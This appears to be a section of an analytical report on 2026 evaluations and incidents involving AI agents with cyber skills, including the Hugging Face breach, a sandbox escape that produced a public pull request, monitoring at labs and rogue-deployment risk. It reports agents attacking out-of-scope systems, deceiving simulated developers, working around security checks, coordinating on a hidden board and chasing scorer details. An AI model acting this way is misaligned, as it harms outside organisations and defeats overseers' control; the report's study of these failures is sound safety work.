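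*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on several attack skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% against 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion, which means avoiding detection, it scored 52% against 51%. A purely general improvement should have raised evasion too, especially since that score had the most room to rise. An agent may therefore get better at breaking into systems without getting better at avoiding detection. However, two models from one company can't show how strong the common factor is, and none of these tests measures ordinary coding.

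### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AISI tests ability more directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on such attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one range, "The Last Ones". AISI has since tested newer models and built harder ranges.

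| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

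Zero Energy, the hardest of the three, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI says the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, which is much like debugging. Both are general-purpose models, so this is good evidence that the skills used in debugging and in breaking into systems overlap.

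GPT-5.6 Sol's results are evidence that a model can be useful for coding without being able to defeat a well-defended network. METR's lowest estimate of its time horizon was 11.3 hours, which isn't a robust figure but still suggests it was a capable programmer. It never completed Zero Energy, although OpenAI's next flagship could both code well and defeat a well-defended network.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The extra access weakens the result as evidence about outside attackers, but it matters less for coding agents, which a company may well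 run on its own network.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### An unrequested attack in a simulation

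Agents on the ranges are told to attack, so the ranges measure ability. In September 2026, AISI published a test that also involved the models' inclination to attack. AISI gave the models a security exercise with a defined scope and recorded whether they attacked software outside it. The exercise was simulated, and the models' cyber classifiers were switched off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

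A completed attack requires both the inclination to try and the ability to succeed, so these rates don't measure inclination alone. If Astra and Sol had each tried in 40% of runs, the same rates would mean that Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, with no difference in inclination. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, including deceiving simulated developers with fake identities, so its inclination was probably stronger too, at least in this setting.

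OpenAI reports that, across its alignment tests as a whole, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model can break fewer rules than its predecessor and still do more damage when it breaks one. OpenAI's claim covers many kinds of restriction, while AISI was looking for one serious kind of failure.

Even when AISI stated more clearly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked for permission. A moderately aligned agent should ask, but asking offers little protection if no human reads the request.

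Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely because it expects no real harm, or behave better because it thinks it is being tested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems. They were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to show that an attacker could use it. The proof is a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

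The agents got past both kinds of isolation, mainly by misusing an internal package store that OpenAI had provided so they could install software. This raises doubts about the controls on the billing job, since an approved package store was one of the stronger ones.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

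*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, examines the agents' conduct. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

These numbers help to separate opportunity, inclination and ability. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents ever used the board. But of the 533 active agents who had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". A few agents made the main discoveries and hundreds of others built on them. Most participants therefore did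 not need the ability to break in alone, and testing agents one at a time would not show what they could do together.

METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about it. Fortune (2026), writing a month before the investigation came out, described a search for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls looking up solutions a main motive, but acknowledges that many agents carried on after finding the right flag. METR's reading explains that persistence better. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether agents had used the intended flaw, so the attack could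 not have improved their scores.

On either account, the agents were working toward a passing score, not trying to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack shows that an agent can do serious harm without hostile aims.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their counts are approximate, but the main events also appear in OpenAI's own report.

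### When an ordinary task cannot be finished

ExploitGym tasks require attacks, so an agent fixing invoices might never behave this way. But OpenAI's technical report also describes some earlier episodes that are closer to ordinary work. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online by compromising the package store. Another agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator powers on its machine and changed the time. A third agent copied a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate.

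All of these tasks were bounded, and at least the first two were missing something the agent needed. Training then rewarded some of the successful workarounds, which probably made later workarounds more likely. OpenAI found these examples by searching through millions of runs, so they don't show how often a blocked agent behaves like this.

The ExploitGym results suggest that impossible tasks are a large part of the danger. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board.

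In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. His confirmation shows that such access has happened outside simulations, but not what the agent's task was or how much skill the access took.

### The case against the inference

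Defenders of bounded tasks can point out that most of this evidence comes from agents without their normal safeguards. In preliminary tests after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and standing instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it was tested on. A company that uses such a product may therefore face a much smaller risk, even though the model's ability is the same. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and it designed the tests after it knew what had gone wrong.

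It is unclear how well GPT-6 Astra can attack hardened systems. Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for cyber risk, partly because the model had broken out of a browser's sandbox and taken full control of a hardened operating system. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different tools. Either way, a company can't assume that its own sandbox would contain the model.

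A brief breach is also much easier than operating independently for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, and many of their runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face cut off their access the next day, and OpenAI later shut down the model. To survive such countermeasures, an agent would need computing power and money that nobody could take away. It would also have to avoid detection, the skill on which Astra improved least.

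But the agents persisted inside OpenAI for longer than this suggests. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Later agents could continue the work of earlier ones, so no single agent had to last for weeks.

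### Rating a task without rating the agent

A rating based on the task alone mostly describes opportunity, because it covers what the agent can reach and what someone will check. Suppose one billing job in 100 offers a way out of the sandbox. An older agent tries to use it 5% of the time and succeeds in one attempt in 1,000. A newer agent tries only 0.5% of the time but succeeds in half its attempts. The numbers are invented, but they give

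older agent: 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.5 breaches per million jobs

newer agent: 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 25 breaches per million jobs

The newer agent is ten times better behaved but 50 times more likely to get out of its sandbox. A scheme that rates only the task would treat the two agents alike. The company could compensate with a stricter sandbox, but it would have to know that the newer agent needed one. If only one job in 10,000 offered the newer agent a way out, its escape rate would fall to 0.25 per million jobs.

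AISI notes that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, so an agent's rating can go out of date without a new release if it is attached to the product's name. AISI has also found that agents achieve more when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a short test may understate what an agent can do in a long job. Good behaviour is harder to establish than capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

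A useful rating for the billing job would therefore specify the model version, the harness, the time and computing power allowed, and any services the agent shares with other agents. A company with hundreds of agents should examine the shared services especially closely. Giving each job its own read-only package store would cost more than running one for all jobs, but an agent stuck on an impossible task could not use its store to leave a message for the next agent.

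## AI research engineering inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories use agents on a far larger scale than a company that runs hundreds of them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. By mid-August, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Much of this work is research engineering, meaning the programming, experiments and analysis involved in building an AI model.

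### Why the work looks bounded

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a small language model learn faster. The agent gets a training program, a fixed dataset and a share of a computing cluster. It changes a setting, trains the model and counts the steps, or rounds of adjustment, the model needs to reach a target score. The input, workspace and output are defined, and a colleague can check the result by running the training again. This is arguably easier to check than the billing fix, because nobody has to work out the right charge for each invoice.

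OpenAI's usage data suggest that agents mostly do this kind of work. In January 2026, most of what its researchers' coding agents wrote was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of research work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

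What strains the label is the use that people make of the results.

| What the agent works on | Result that people can check | What a hidden fault could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The small model reaches its target sooner | Every later model trained with that code |
| Training data | The file has fewer errors and duplicates | What the next model learns to do |
| A grader, which scores answers during training | Its scores match a sample marked by people | Which behaviour training rewards |
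| A monitor for other agents | It catches most of the recorded test cases | Whether anyone notices later misconduct |

A rounding error in an invoicing task affects only the invoices, but a faulty grader can change how the next model behaves, and that model may then do the research for its own successor. The workspace is also much larger than a folder. A research cluster can contain thousands of processors, other teams' experiments and the weights (the numbers that training produces) of unreleased models.

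### The public pull request

Even the small-model experiment can go wrong, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains. It describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

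In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a new way to reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of training, which significantly improved the result.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one got past the restriction after about an hour and opened pull request 287 on the benchmark's public repository.

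The agent made two mistakes. First, it followed a sentence in the benchmark's documentation instead of a direct instruction from OpenAI, much as in a prompt injection but with no attacker. It may have been honestly confused about which instruction took priority. Second, it kept trying after the sandbox refused the connection, when moderate alignment required it to stop and report.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, and together they reduced the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. Opus had read the pull request and used its idea. The disclosure probably did little harm, and it helped the other participants. But if the agent had published a trade secret or a dangerous method, closing the pull request would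 have been too late to keep others from seeing it.

OpenAI describes another case in which the model, while working on a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions and tried to recover them. After a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and said so both to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who approved actions one at a time might have missed where they were leading.

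### Pause and limited return

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions in long sessions, because its models had been getting worse at this as sessions went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

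OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The harm was low in that case partly because the command happened to time out.

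OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company tested its own safeguards on cases it already knew about, and the model did not necessarily repeat its misconduct in a replay. On the day OpenAI published this account, it shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The compromise was part of the Hugging Face incident and may have involved a different model, but it suggests that a few weeks without a reported problem can mean nobody has noticed one yet.

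### Confinement on a research cluster

OpenAI's confinement failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This appears to be the network-filter failure that Ghosh cited. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had barred internet access.

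Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which gave access to the live internet. OpenAI fixed them and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out a route that takes more effort, and the pull request shows that an agent may spend an hour looking for one. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, also reported several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

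An agent can train a model on supplied data without internet access, so a laboratory can restrict its agents' network access more tightly than a company whose agents need to answer customers. But an agent without internet access still shares the cluster with everything else on it. For most research jobs, the important boundary is therefore between the agent's own experiment and everyone else's.

Restricting one model can also move the work to others. OpenAI had already held a separate two-week pause over the summer in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it imposed further security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount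 used by other models rose by 17.2%. Researchers had apparently found other uses for the computing power freed, since the rise made up for about 85% of the fall. This implies that the other models had been using nearly three times as much as the Astra-class models before the restrictions. If the other models were weaker, the shift reduced the risk, but restricting one model doesn't stop others from doing the same kind of research.

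### Checking research results

Agents do best on tasks where a metric can determine success. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program or making code run faster. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement or an understanding of how an adversary would behave. In OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A success rate for such tasks therefore reflects the supervisor's work as well as the agent's.

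A metric also measures only part of what researchers want to know. Re-running the speedrun can confirm that a small model learned in fewer steps, but not that the same trick will work on a model thousands of times larger, or that the larger model will behave as well as one trained the old way. When agents run hundreds of experiments, someone also has to judge which improvements arose by chance, as in the discount analysis.

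Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company relies heavily on automatic checks. An online monitor examines every agent action on Anthropic's main internal platform before it runs. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, go to people. This works well if the automated reviewers choose the right 50, but the people who read those 50 can't tell from them what was left out.

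### Undoing a training run

Laboratories can undo much of their engineering work because they keep earlier versions of the code and save copies of a model as it trains. If a model is faulty, they can discard it and restart from an earlier copy, though they lose the computing time spent since that copy was saved.

That stops being enough once other work depends on the model. Suppose an agent's faulty grader rewards confident wrong answers, and researchers use the resulting model to write training data for two more. After repairing the grader, they still have to trace and replace three models and at least two datasets. Detection lag matters more here than in the billing service because each new model can spread the fault further. Ideas are even harder to withdraw, since nobody can remove a published training method from the work of people who have read about it.

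### Restraint and unauthorised deployments

An agent's most serious failure of restraint would be to set up more agents without telling anyone. METR calls this a rogue deployment, a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how plausible this was at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

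METR considered whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. For instance, they couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

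The evidence on agents' motives is mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. But an agent could start a rogue deployment simply to get more agents working on its task.

METR is frank about the limits on its independence. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. Other terms favoured them:

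- A company could leave the exercise without any public notice, until it approved the release of its information.
- It could remove or anonymise non-public facts, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR needs good relations with the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

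The option to withdraw silently is the most worrying for readers, because a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to use it. However, the published conclusion was not flattering, and all the named companies stayed.

The finding also goes out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and its evidence predates the incidents of July and September. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

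### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure how far agents have taken over its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures for the public, alongside the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The measure rates each kind of work on a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

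| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or higher | At least large parts of the task, under close human direction | Over 90% |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, from finding the problem to deploying a solution | None |

The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure could be too high if the models overrated AI's contribution. A person can still be in charge of a task that AI "leads", and the task could still be well bounded. The index doesn't measure how closely the supervisor checked the result.

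Nor does the index measure speed. If the shares represented working time, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all while everything else stayed the same, research would go only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and AI do together.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI itself. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the gain might be limited to well-specified tasks that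 a program or a language model can grade. Those are the tasks that look most like bounded work.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on conclusions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* complains more broadly that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

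### The case for using agents on this work

Defenders of the intermediate tier can argue that most research engineering is still supervised coding, scored by a metric. People decide which results go into a major model, so a bad experiment usually wastes only computing time. On this view, the right response to the incidents is better sandboxes, and it would make no sense to give up agents that troubleshoot infrastructure and find faster training methods.

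Safety research provides a stronger argument for using agents in AI research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and could help build defences against dangerous agents. If laboratories used agents to make models more capable but kept them out of safety work, safety would fall further behind. Anthropic's figures suggest that agents already contribute to safety work. In a single sample week in July, it received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic itself calls compute an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power.

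Many safety tasks are also easy to bound. For example, an agent can build a monitor and run it on recorded sessions in which people have already marked the misconduct. Someone can then test the monitor on sessions the agent has never seen.

### The case for a higher tier

Critics can reply that the hardest safety questions have no such answer key. A monitor has to work against a future model that may try to evade it, and METR found agents weak at this kind of reasoning about adversaries. Gaming a test produces wrong invoices in the billing service, but in safety research it produces false confidence in the next model, which the company may then trust with more work.

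OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep up. METR's estimate of a doubled pace adds to the concern, because it would leave people less time to find a fault before another model depends on it.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AI research" as one job. A training experiment on a public benchmark, run on an isolated machine, can reasonably stay in the intermediate tier. The pull request came from such an experiment, and a tighter sandbox would have prevented it. Work on training data, graders, monitors or the permissions of other agents belongs in a higher tier, because a good score on the metric doesn't show that the work is safe to rely on.

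A learning-rate trick that is harmless in a small experimental model can later be copied into the company's flagship model. A laboratory could therefore let agents experiment freely in isolation and require much stricter human review before any result enters a major training run or a safeguard. Agents would still find ideas almost as quickly, but the laboratory would be slower to use them. This approach depends on reviewers having enough time and understanding to reject a change even when it has improved every metric they can see.
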